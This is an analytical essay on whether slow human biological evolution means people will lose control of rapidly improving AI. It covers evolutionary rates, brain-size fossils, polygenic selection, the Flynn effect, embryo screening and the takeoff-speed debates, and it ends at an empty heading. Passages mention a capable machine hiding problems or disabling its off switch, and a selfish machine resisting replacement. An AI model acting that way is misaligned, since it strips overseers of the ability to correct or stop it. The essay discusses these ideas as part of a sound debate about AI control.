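# Biological evolution and technological change as models for the pace of machine intelligence

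## The claim that slow evolution leaves humans behind

Biological evolution changes a species over thousands or millions of years, while engineers can replace a machine within months. Since the nineteenth century, writers have cited this difference as a reason to expect machines to surpass their builders and escape their control. The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the argument its best-known modern wording in a BBC interview, which aired on 2 December 2014 according to the news site Rappler. He said that full artificial intelligence would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his next sentence: "Humans, who are limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded."

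In the Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, Hawking said that genetic engineering could improve the human race but would take about 18 years to show benefits, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He took that figure from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval.

Hawking's 18 years is the delay before a first result, presumably the time a child with altered genes needs to grow up, while his 18 months is a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double at its current rate. During the 18-year wait, a computer on his schedule would double in speed 12 times and end up about 4,100 times as fast. Genetic engineering is also not evolution in the usual sense, since it would let people choose genes directly. It is slow because of the human generation time, the average time between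 the birth of parents and the birth of their offspring. For a machine, the generation time is the interval between one version of a system and the next.

### Butler's version

The English writer Samuel Butler made much the same comparison four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863, he compared the simple lever with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, and contrasted the "gigantic strides" of machinery with the slow progress of animals and plants. Darwin's mechanism was natural selection, in which a population changes because some inherited variants leave more descendants than others. Butler thought that human use selected among machines in the same way. People keep and copy the machines that serve them well and abandon the rest, so watches might one day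 drive clocks to extinction.

Butler later recalled that this letter was the first part he wrote of his novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872. In the novel, the argument comes from a treatise by a writer in an imaginary country, which the narrator translates, so not every line is necessarily Butler's own opinion. The treatise writer fears "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and he sees no reason to count on a matching advance in human powers. He wants people to restrain the machines while they still can. In the next chapter, *The Machines*, he returns to the point, saying that the human body took many millions of years to reach its present shape and never advanced nearly as fast as machines have.

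He also has an argument that does not depend on speed. Someone might object that machines are servants, and that a machine which stops serving people dies out. He replies that the servant turns into the master by imperceptible steps, because people come to depend on it. Strip humanity of every tool and all mechanical knowledge, and it would be extinct in six weeks. Anyone who refuses to use the best machines loses out to competitors who do use them. All of this could happen with machines that improved quite slowly. Dependence also ran the other way in 1863: Butler's letter points out that machines need people to build and repair them, and he expected them to treat people kindly for that reason, much as people treat horses and dogs. (The letter nonetheless ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. The treatise writer would settle for as many as people can do without.)

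### Four premises

Neither Butler nor Hawking laid the reasoning out step by step. Hawking's conclusion was that machines would supersede humans, and to get from there to a conclusion about control one has to add a link between competing with machines and controlling them. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Human biology changes slowly.
2. Machine intelligence improves fast.
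3. People can control machines only if they keep up with them.
4. People can keep up only through changes in their biology.

Each part of the claim needs different evidence. Fossils, genomes and breeding records show how fast bodies change. Researchers can track machines from year to year through records of computing power and test performance. Measurements of speed alone cannot settle whether control requires keeping up. That question also calls for cases in which a slower or less able party supervised a faster one, and for evidence on how long people and institutions take to notice a problem and act. The claim that biology is the only way to keep up can be tested by checking whether human abilities grew during periods when human bodies hardly changed.

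### Comparing the two speeds

A tooth and a computer share no unit, so a comparison of their speeds needs a measure in which units drop out. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed one in 1949, in a paper that the collection *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990) reprints. He counted proportional change, so that a bone growing by 10% scores the same whether it started at one centimetre or thirty. His unit, the darwin, is a change by a factor of e (about 2.718) per million years:

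rate in darwins = ln(x₂ / x₁) / t

Here x₁ and x₂ are the trait's values at the start and the end, t is the time between them in millions of years, and ln is the natural logarithm. In Haldane's data on fossil horses, the height of one molar cusp rose from 4.67 to 8.36 millimetres in about 16 million years. The logarithm of the ratio is 0.582, and dividing by 16 gives 0.036 darwins. Haldane thought that a rate of one darwin would be exceptional in nature, but he noted that domesticated animals and plants had changed at rates of thousands of darwins. So the slowness in Hawking's argument is more a feature of natural selection in the wild than of living tissue, and a breeder who picks the parents can produce change much faster.

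When a quantity doubles, x₂/x₁ is 2 and ln 2 is 0.693, so the rate in darwins is 0.693 divided by the doubling time in millions of years. A tooth that doubles in length in ten million years, Haldane's own illustration, evolves at 0.069 darwins. Hawking's doubling time of 18 months is 0.0000015 million years, which gives about 462,000 darwins, nearly seven million times the rate for the tooth.

Most of that gap comes from how much changes in each generation, and only a little from the shorter generations of machines. Haldane also calculated change per generation. With five-year generations, the tooth in his example grows by 0.000035% per generation. If a new generation of computers arrives every 18 months and doubles the performance of the last, the ratio between the two rates per generation is still about two million to one.

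A rate in darwins depends on what is measured, though. Frozen Evolution, an online text on evolutionary biology, warns against comparing a change in length with a change in volume. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its volume grows eightfold, and since ln 8 is three times ln 2, the rate for volume is three times the rate for length. The problem is worse for computers, because speed and memory only contribute to machine intelligence, and doubling either need not double anything that a person would recognise as ability. The figure of 462,000 darwins describes hardware, and growth in the ability of AI systems would have to be measured separately.

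A machine's rate of improvement is also easy to confuse with its level of ability. It can improve very quickly and still be far less capable than a person. Butler's treatise writer recognized this when he granted that the human body was still more versatile than the steam engine, and asked what the engine might become given even half as long to develop. Suppose, unrealistically, that ability is a single quantity and that a machine has one thousandth of the human amount. If its ability doubles every 18 months, it needs ten doublings, or 15 years, to catch up. Starting from one millionth, it needs 30 years. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, raised an objection about the level of machine ability when he told the BBC that people would stay in charge for "a decently long time". He thought the necessary computing power and algorithms were still a long way off, though he expected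 them within a few decades.

The exact speed of evolution matters little here. By the same arithmetic, a human trait evolving at one darwin would change by 0.0015% in 15 years, and one evolving at a thousand darwins would change by 1.5%. Neither change would noticeably shift the date when machines catch up, so the argument would be unaffected even if the premise about slow biology were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Far more depends on whether machines keep improving until they reach the human level and then pass it.

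### Could machines stop short, or speed up?

In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a comment on Hawking from Goldsmiths, University of London, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control argues that machines will stop short. He accepts that if a program could realise every aspect of the human mind, a runaway would eventually follow. What he denies is that any program could, and this amounts to denying the premise about machine intelligence: however fast the progress, it runs into a ceiling. He has three reasons:

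- Computers lack understanding. Here he relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a program answers questions about Chinese stories appropriately and understands none of them.
- They lack consciousness. If running a program were enough for conscious experience, he argues, then consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in a cup of tea.
- They lack mathematical insight, which the physicist Roger Penrose held to be something no computation can produce.

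The first two reasons do not affect the argument about control. Searle's thought experiment starts from a program that gives good answers, and Searle disputes only whether the program understands them. A machine with no understanding in Searle's sense, and no experience of anything, could still design a better machine or get around a restriction. Penrose's claim is more relevant because it implies that machines will fail at some tasks, so what machines prove in mathematics can be evidence against it. The Goldsmiths comment also concedes much of the danger. It warns that autonomous weapons well below human intelligence could escalate a conflict disastrously when pitted against each other, which would be a loss of control without any machine smarter than humans.

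Hawking expected AI to improve at an increasing rate through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and the improved systems make further improvements. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. A few years earlier, Good (1962) had written that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and he proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming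 larger.

Good's reasoning does not determine how fast machine intelligence would improve. If every doubling took half as long as the one before, starting from 18 months, infinitely many doublings would fit into three years, which is physically impossible. If each improvement were harder to find than the last, each doubling could just as well take longer than the one before, even with machines doing all the work. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine is compatible with both cases, so we need evidence about AI research to judge which is closer to the truth.

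### From speed to control

Human control here means people's ability to notice, correct, restrict or stop what AI systems do. It does not require people to be as intelligent as the system. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though Turing added that humans, as a species, should still feel greatly humbled. To stop a machine this way, a person must see the trouble in time, be able to reach the switch and be willing to use it.

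"Keeping up" can mean matching a machine's ability or reacting before the harm is done, and the premise that control requires keeping up is much more plausible in the second sense. How quickly people and institutions react has little to do with the pace of evolution. A more capable machine might hide the trouble or disable the off switch, however, in which case its ability would matter too. Butler's point about dependence concerns people's willingness to use the switch. If they would starve without the machines, they may not dare to turn them off even when the switch works perfectly.

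Good thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In 1962 he had also wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, with the United Nations in charge of it. He did not conclude that people must lose control. His hopes rested on a cooperative machine and a political institution, neither of which requires human brains to evolve.

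The remaining premise is that people can keep up only through biology. Dick Ahlstrom, science editor of the Irish Times, disputed it in *Stephen Hawking's warning on end of the human race is wrong*. He pointed out that the same slow evolution has given people large brains that learn extremely quickly and adjust to new situations. What people learn can also outlast them through cumulative culture. They learn knowledge and techniques from others, improve them and pass them on, so these build up over generations. Passing on improvements acquired during a lifetime is called Lamarckian inheritance, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Culture and software work this way, although genes mostly do not.

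Butler's own example, the progress from the lever to the Great Eastern, fits this better than it fits his conclusion. Engineers made that progress by building on one another's work, while human bodies barely changed. Comparing machines with human genes means comparing one of the fastest-changing things people have produced with the slowest-changing thing about them. But culture still depends on brains, and every child has to start learning from the beginning with the brain that evolution supplies.

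## How fast natural selection changes the human brain

The human brain took about three million years to reach its present size. Researchers estimate the brain volume of extinct species from the space inside fossil skulls. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, volume rose from about 450 cubic centimetres in *Australopithecus*, an extinct human relative whose brain was about the size of a great ape's, to 1,350–1,500 in modern humans and Neanderthals. Tripling in three million years is a rate of ln 3 divided by 3, or 0.37 darwins.

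A rate calculated from two end points ignores the skulls in between. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, pooled 14 earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils covering 3.19 million years and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of brain volume. The slope was 0.416 darwins. When he averaged the skulls within blocks of 100,000 years, it fell to 0.379, so about 0.4 darwins is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, brain volume doubles in roughly 1.7 million years, and the computers in Hawking's comparison double about a million times as fast.

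This rate is fast for a fossil trait. Even if we divide it by three to compare a volume with a length, the brain grew about four times as fast as the molars of Haldane's horses. But over a human generation of 25 years, a brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres would gain only about 14 cubic millimetres, less than a drop of water.

### Steady growth or jumps?

Brain size changed less evenly than the straight line implies. Gingerich found little net change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change again until 0.7 million years ago, and then growth until near the end of the last ice age, followed by a slight decline. The boundaries between these periods are blurred, and he found no simple explanation for any of them in the records of climate, animal life or human behaviour.

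Biologists have long argued about whether hominin brains grew within species or increased suddenly in size when a new species appeared. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 measurements of skull capacity to separate the two possibilities. They tested whether later members of a species had larger brains than earlier members, and whether, after allowing for body size and shared ancestry, later species had larger brains than earlier ones. Because the age, species and family tree of many fossils are uncertain, they ran each model on 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different plausible tree.

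Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew over time within species. They found no separate trend with time between species, although larger-bodied species had larger brains. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict brain size. They conclude that ordinary change within populations accounts for the whole increase. Brains grew faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals.

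Not everyone interprets the fossils this way. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes long periods without growth in brain size, both in single regions and across the Old World, and argues that a process working within species should have left a smoother record. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with two jumps, about 1.9 million years ago and about 100,000 years ago. The earlier jump enlarged the brain by 80%, while lakes in the East African Rift repeatedly filled and dried out.

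Some of this disagreement probably comes from the time scales people use. Gingerich's data resemble stasis when he compares skulls over short intervals and steady growth when he fits one line to the whole series. Püschel and colleagues also rely on sorting fossils into species, which specialists dispute, though their result held up under alternative classifications. Neither issue changes the estimated pace much. Even if the whole 80% jump took place within the half million years of Gingerich's earlier growth phase, the rate would be about 1.2 darwins, which is three times the long-run average but still hundreds of thousands of times slower than Hawking's computers.

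Brains could have changed faster than they did. Gingerich extrapolates from his series that average brain size changed by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, in line with the typical value from field studies of living populations. (The standard deviation measures the usual spread between individuals, which for human brain size is about 10% of the average.) If every change had been an increase, brains would have tripled in under 2,000 years, but increases and decreases mostly cancelled out. I would not rely heavily on the 0.15 figure, since it drops to 0.003 once the data are grouped and smoothed, and some of it must be noise from small samples and uncertain dates.

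Brain volume is also a poor guide to intelligence. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres. Fossils are therefore much weaker evidence of how fast intelligence increased than of how fast the brain grew.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict how far a herd or crop will change in one generation with a short formula, and it applies to people too:

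response = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is the gap between the whole population's average and the average of those who become parents, counting each parent once per child. Heritability here is the share of the variation between individuals that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on. The response is the change in the average from the parents' whole generation to the children's generation, if the environment stays the same.

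Test designers scale IQ to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If heritability is 0.5 and parents average 102, the selection differential is 2 points and the response is 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so the children average 101. They don't inherit the other point because half of the parents' advantage came from upbringing, luck and other things that genes do not carry.

A selection differential of 2 points is quite strong. In a bell-shaped distribution, the upper half of the population averages about 12 points above the mean and the lower half about 12 points below it. To produce this differential, the upper half would need to have about 40% more children than the lower half. If this continued for 15 generations, or about 375 years, the average would rise by one standard deviation.

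We can also use the equation to estimate the strength of past selection from the fossil record. Gingerich's long-run rate is about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. If the heritability of brain size was 0.5, the average parent's brain was only 0.0002 standard deviations larger than its generation's average, or about 0.03 cubic centimetres at the modern size. This is a net figure over three million years, so selection in any particular century may have been much stronger, in either direction.

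### Selection in living populations

Measuring selection today requires records of how many children each person had and some measure of the genes involved. Researchers measure the genes with a polygenic score. They first estimate, in a large sample, how strongly each of many genetic variants is associated with a trait such as years of schooling. Then they add up the variants each person carries, weighted by those estimates.

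*Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) compared a genetic score for educational attainment with the family histories of 109,120 Icelanders. People with higher scores had children later and had fewer of them. The pattern was stronger in women, and it remained after adjusting for how much education people had, so time spent at university cannot be the whole explanation. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. The score captures only part of the relevant genetic variation, and Kong and colleagues thought the full genetic component could be falling two or three times as fast.

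If the heritability of IQ is 0.5, its genetic part has a standard deviation of about 10.6 points. A fall of 0.03 standard deviations per decade would then lower IQ by about 0.3 points per decade, if the genetic variants associated with schooling affected IQ equally strongly. They may not, because staying in school also depends on health, personality and family.

The United States has a similar pattern. *When genes and environment disagree* (Courtiol, Tropf and Mills, 2016) discusses Beauchamp's evidence of selection there against genetic variants associated with education. Among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, the estimated effect was a loss of about 1.5 months of schooling per generation, but actual schooling rose far more than that over the same generations. In Iceland too, education levels rose while the score fell. Kári Stefánsson, one of the researchers on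 the Icelandic study, said in a statement quoted by ZME Science that this happened because people control the education system in which these genes have their effects.

The direction of selection can differ between the sexes. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports opposite relationships between education and number of children in men and women, and cites similar patterns from the Nordic countries. The Icelandic decline depends on who has children and when, which can change within a generation, so there is little reason to project it far ahead.

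### Ten thousand years of ancient DNA

Ancient DNA covers some of the timescales between those of fossils and family registers. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East across 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people.

Migration makes selection difficult to detect. The geneticist David Reich, who led the research with Ali Akbari, gives an example in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*. About 4,500 years ago, herders from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas moved into Europe and contributed 40% to 80% of the later population's DNA. Almost every variant changed in frequency, whether or not it helped anyone survive. To separate selection from the effects of migration, Akbari and colleagues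 used the genetic similarity between all the people in their sample to predict how common each variant should be. They then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction. A variant under steady selection should change in frequency in the same direction across many separate places and periods.

Researchers found 479 places in the genome where selection in one direction was more than 99% probable, many of them linked to immunity. Yet this kind of selection explained only about 2% of all change in the frequency of genetic variants.

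Traits like intelligence depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores to look for selection on such traits. Over 10,000 years, the average score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. The podcast's introduction rounds the first figure up to "roughly a full standard deviation". Most of the rise happened more than about 2,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues also tested a score for brain volume and found no sign of selection on it.

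A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in 400 generations is fast for evolution, about 18 times the long-run rate for brain volume, but slow on a human time scale. Even if each standard deviation of the score corresponded to 15 IQ points, the gain would be 11 points in 10,000 years, or about a hundredth of a point per decade. The schooling score has been falling in Iceland about 16 times as fast as it rose in the ancient data. At that rate, the decline would cancel the 10,000-year rise in about 630 years.

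### What the scores mean

A higher score may not have made people in the Bronze Age more intelligent. Researchers built these scores from data on people in modern industrial societies, and intelligence tests and secondary schools did not exist 5,000 years ago. Akbari and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of selection on the exact trait that a modern study measured. They also found that variants which raise the scores for schooling and intelligence overlap heavily with variants that lower the risk of traits related to type 2 diabetes. People with these variants may have had more children because of their metabolism, which would have raised the cognitive scores as a side effect.

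Population structure can also bias a polygenic score. People with different ancestry differ both in their genes and in how they live, and if a study does not fully correct for this, its score will partly track ancestry. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes how geneticists believed they had found selection on height in Europe, until work published in 2019 showed that all or nearly all of the signal came from this error. *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, from the same newsletter, adds that scores count variants that merely accompany a trait along with those that cause it.

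Akbari and colleagues knew this history and checked for the problem. Height appeared to be under overwhelmingly strong selection without their correction, but the signal disappeared once they applied it. The signal for schooling survived when they took the variants' effects from studies in East Asia, where ancestry varies along different lines. Studies that compare members of the same family avoid the problem altogether, but they gave much weaker support. Schooling passed all three tests, but only at the loose threshold that researchers use for a single comparison.

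I find it plausible that selection changed how common these variants are, but how much that changed anyone's ability is unknown. Comparisons of living populations by their polygenic scores are even less reliable. *Interpreting polygenic scores, polygenic adaptation, and human phenotypic differences* notes that strong selection behind differences between populations has mainly been verifiable for diet, infectious disease and skin colour, and urges caution about dramatic claims beyond these. The ancient data come from one region, so they cannot show whether people elsewhere changed less, more or in the same way.

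### IQ gains without selection

During the twentieth century, IQ scores in many countries rose by about 3 points per decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after the New Zealand researcher James Flynn. His *Massive IQ Gains in 14 Nations* (1987) reported rises of 5 to 25 points within one generation. Test designers keep resetting the average to 100, so the rise shows up only when people take an old test or researchers compare raw scores.

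The breeder's equation rules out selection as the cause of the rise in IQ scores. Three points per decade is 7.5 points in a 25-year generation. With a heritability of 0.5, that would need a selection differential of 15 points. Even if the entire lower half of the population had no children, the differential would be only about 12. Selection in some of these countries was probably lowering scores slightly, as the Icelandic and American data indicate. Researchers usually attribute the rise to better nutrition and health, longer schooling, smaller families and more practice with abstract problems, but they still argue about how much each contributed.

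The gains were largest on abstract pattern puzzles and much smaller on arithmetic and vocabulary, so part of the rise may reflect familiarity with the kind of thinking that earns high scores rather than greater intelligence. Even if we discount much of the rise, people improved on a broad set of mental tasks hundreds of times faster than natural selection would allow at the rate estimated from ancient DNA. This counts against the premise that human abilities can grow only through genetic change.

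Test scores will not necessarily keep rising. In Norway, Denmark and Finland, scores on the tests that young men take for military service stopped rising in the 1990s and then fell. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg's *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) compares brothers across three decades of Norwegian birth cohorts. Brothers have the same parents, so a change in which families were having children could not explain differences between older and younger brothers. The rise, the turning point and the decline all appeared within families. Whatever raised the scores had stopped or reversed, and it was not genetic. Hawking, by contrast, expected computer performance to keep doubling.

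### Choosing embryos

Deliberate selection could be much faster than natural selection, because it does not depend on differences in how many children people have. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body. A laboratory can then take a few cells from each embryo and calculate its polygenic scores, and the parents can use the scores to choose which embryo to implant.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. This follows from a heritability of 0.5 and perfect prediction of genetic effects from DNA, since about half of the inherited variation lies between siblings and 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) is 7.5. Choosing the best of two embryos would then add 4.2 points on average, the best of ten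 11.5, and the best of a hundred 18.8. Returns diminish quickly because each additional embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

Real genetic scores are far less accurate. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani, Or Zuk and colleagues calculated that the top-scoring embryo in a typical group would be only about 2.5 IQ points above the group's average. They also examined large families with grown children, and in most of them the sibling with the highest score for height was not the tallest. Better scores should increase the gain, but IVF often yields only a few usable embryos, and not every implanted embryo leads to a birth.

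Some companies already screen embryos for predicted intelligence. The Guardian reported in *US startup charging couples to 'screen embryos for IQ'* (2024) that Heliospect Genomics was offering the service for up to $50,000 and claiming gains of more than six IQ points. Two other American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, advertised embryo scores for intelligence in 2025. The companies' claims rest on how well the scores predict differences between people who are already alive. The first publicly known child from an embryo screened with polygenic scores, in that case for disease risk, was born in 2020, so nobody can yet check such predictions against adults who were screened as embryos.

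Embryo selection would also have little effect on average IQ if few parents used it. If one birth in 50 involved embryo selection and each of those children gained 3 IQ points, the average for that year's births would rise by 0.06 points. The Flynn effect raised the average by about five times as much in a single year. A few very able people might matter more than the average, for example if they went into research on machines.

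Shulman and Bostrom also considered a way to avoid waiting for each generation to grow up. If biologists could turn embryonic stem cells into eggs and sperm, they could breed several generations in the laboratory, choosing the best embryos each time. On their optimistic assumptions, five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten might raise IQ by up to 65 points. Researchers have made working eggs from stem cells in mice, but not in humans. The technique would speed up only the breeding, so a child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would still not turn 18 until about 2045, and would need several more years of training before designing or supervising a machine.

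## Why human power grew faster than human brains

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) used genetic evidence to estimate that about ten thousand humans were alive two million years ago. The population now exceeds eight billion, about 800,000 times as large. World product, the market value of everything people produce, grew by a factor of roughly 50 million on Hanson's figures, while the human brain tripled in size over a somewhat longer period.

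Much of this growth came after brains had stopped getting bigger. At Hanson's growth rate for hunter-gatherers, ten thousand people would have become about five million by 5000 BC, when farming began to dominate. The population has since grown another 1,600 times, while brains have stayed about the same size or shrunk slightly.

People who expect AI to improve suddenly often cite this history as a precedent. Fairly small changes to an ape's brain led to a species that builds spacecraft, so a small change to an AI system might also greatly expand what it can do. A jump like that would leave people little time to notice a problem and respond. The strength of this precedent depends on what caused the human jump.

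### Did intelligence get harder to improve?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence about Good's intelligence explosion. He wants to know how much a system gains when it uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence. He compares this process to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, which depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Self-improvement also dies out if each gain in intelligence makes the next one much harder to find.

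Yudkowsky thinks the human record rules out steep versions of the idea that every further step in ability needs several times as much hardware as the last. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and human intelligence did not require brains a hundred times as large.

He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and further thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour keeping the saving, and brains would shrink. But brains grew for much of human evolution, so better organisation must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

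The fossils show no slowdown either. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took no longer than the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If returns had diminished steeply, it should have taken many times as long.

But selection for intelligence may have become stronger over time, and that could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that it almost certainly did become stronger. He answers with two standard formulas for a new mutation that gives its carriers a fractional advantage s in offspring, in a population of N:

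chance of spreading to everyone ≈ 2s

time to spread ≈ 2 ln(N) / s generations

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs 875 generations, or about 22,000 years, to do so. With a 0.03% advantage, the chance is 0.06% and the spread takes over two million years. So if mutations for intelligence had come to offer almost no advantage, human intelligence would have more or less stopped evolving.

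These formulas measure gains in offspring, however, while an AI system improving itself needs gains in ability. A slightly cleverer person might have many more children only because mates prize cleverness. Yudkowsky accepts that such sexual selection would weaken his inference. He also allows that the benefits of bigger brains may have levelled off recently. Difficult births could explain why heads stopped growing, but some people with unusually large heads were born without harming their mothers, and Neanderthal brains may have been larger than ours.

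Farming, science and computers made people far more powerful, but nobody could use that power to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. An AI system could buy processors and rewrite its own algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects its abilities to grow much more steeply than human power did. This is plausible where thinking is the bottleneck, but a better mind helps less where progress has to wait for experiments or new factories.

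### What natural selection favoured

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argues that the jump in human power need not happen again with AI. The number of offspring a chimpanzee has depends very little on its ability to design technology or pass on knowledge. Simple changes that would have greatly improved these abilities could therefore go unused for millions of years. Once selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly. Even then, selection worked on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, although the group gains enormously.

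Engineers, by contrast, choose AI systems for their usefulness at every stage. Christiano expects them to find the simple improvements early, so that usefulness rises fairly smoothly. In his "slow takeoff", world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, about six times the recent rate.

Yudkowsky responded in a running commentary on the essay, published with a conversation between the two as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He pointed out that natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in the time since humans and chimpanzees separated, yet those few changes made people better at an enormous range of tasks. A small change to a mind can evidently have very broad effects, whatever selection favoured at the time, and AI developers might come across one like it. Similar technology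 also does not guarantee similar results. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) divides Christiano's reply into two claims. Ngo gives roughly 50% to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. His counterexample to the second claim is the neglect of neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. If Christiano needs both claims and they are independent, the chance that he is right is about 15%. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting sudden progress, because he thought the debate covered a small share of what matters.

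A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objects that Ngo's second claim doesn't address Christiano's argument, which depends on what people select for, not on how well they select. Even clumsy developers would see fairly steady gains in usefulness if they kept selecting for it.

That seems right, as long as developers can measure what they care about. Ngo worried that they would train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope the skills carried over to other tasks. An ability that nobody tests could then grow unnoticed until someone uses it. Christiano's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI must repeat the human jump, but a much weaker reason to expect the abilities most relevant to control to appear gradually.

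### Culture as the cause

The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich and the ecologist Peter Richerson attribute most of the human advantage to cumulative culture. They argue that even very intelligent people could not invent from scratch the tools and techniques they live by. People depend on what earlier generations worked out, so human power could keep growing while brains stayed the same size.

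Small improvements in copying can have large effects. If each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill reaches an average of 1/(1 − p) learners, counting the first who gets it wrong. That average is 10 learners at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A modest change in the brain that made copying more reliable might therefore let knowledge build up where it had previously been lost. Ngo saw this as one way AI abilities might also increase quickly.

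Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested whether young children are better than apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. They gave the same 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. Social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a hint about where a reward was, and solving a puzzle after watching someone else solve it.

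On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74% and the apes 33% to 36%. The chimpanzees did better than the children at adding quantities and using the stick. If humans simply had more general intelligence from early childhood, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

Both apes and children had to learn from and communicate with a human experimenter, which probably favoured the children. On the other hand, the chimpanzees were 10 years old on average and the children were toddlers, so equal scores on the physical tasks do not mean equal potential. The results fit the idea that children start with unusual skills for absorbing culture, but they cannot show how much of an adult's reasoning comes from culture and how much from a larger brain.

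Human power probably required both better brains and the ability to share knowledge. Yudkowsky considers the objection that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra even if they could transfer skills directly from one brain to another. He also takes seriously the possibility that human power came from a one-time gain. Speech and writing let people build on one another's thinking over centuries, and a species can only start accumulating knowledge once. AI systems that learn from human writing already have access to what people have accumulated, so they cannot gain as much from that step.

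AI systems might gain a great deal by accumulating knowledge more efficiently. People pass on skills slowly and with many errors, while an AI system could give a copy of itself everything it has learned. The printing press offers some support for this view. It improved communication without changing anyone's brain, and Yudkowsky notes that its gains seem to have been much larger than those from writing or speech.

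Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects a related argument. The argument is that evolution slowly built human brains, which then gained new abilities through learning much faster than evolution could have provided them. By analogy, AI training might produce something that gains abilities far faster than training could provide them. The cultural explanation weakens this analogy. Chimpanzees also learn within their lifetimes, but their power has not grown rapidly, because most of what a chimpanzee learns is lost when it dies.

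### Hanson's growth modes

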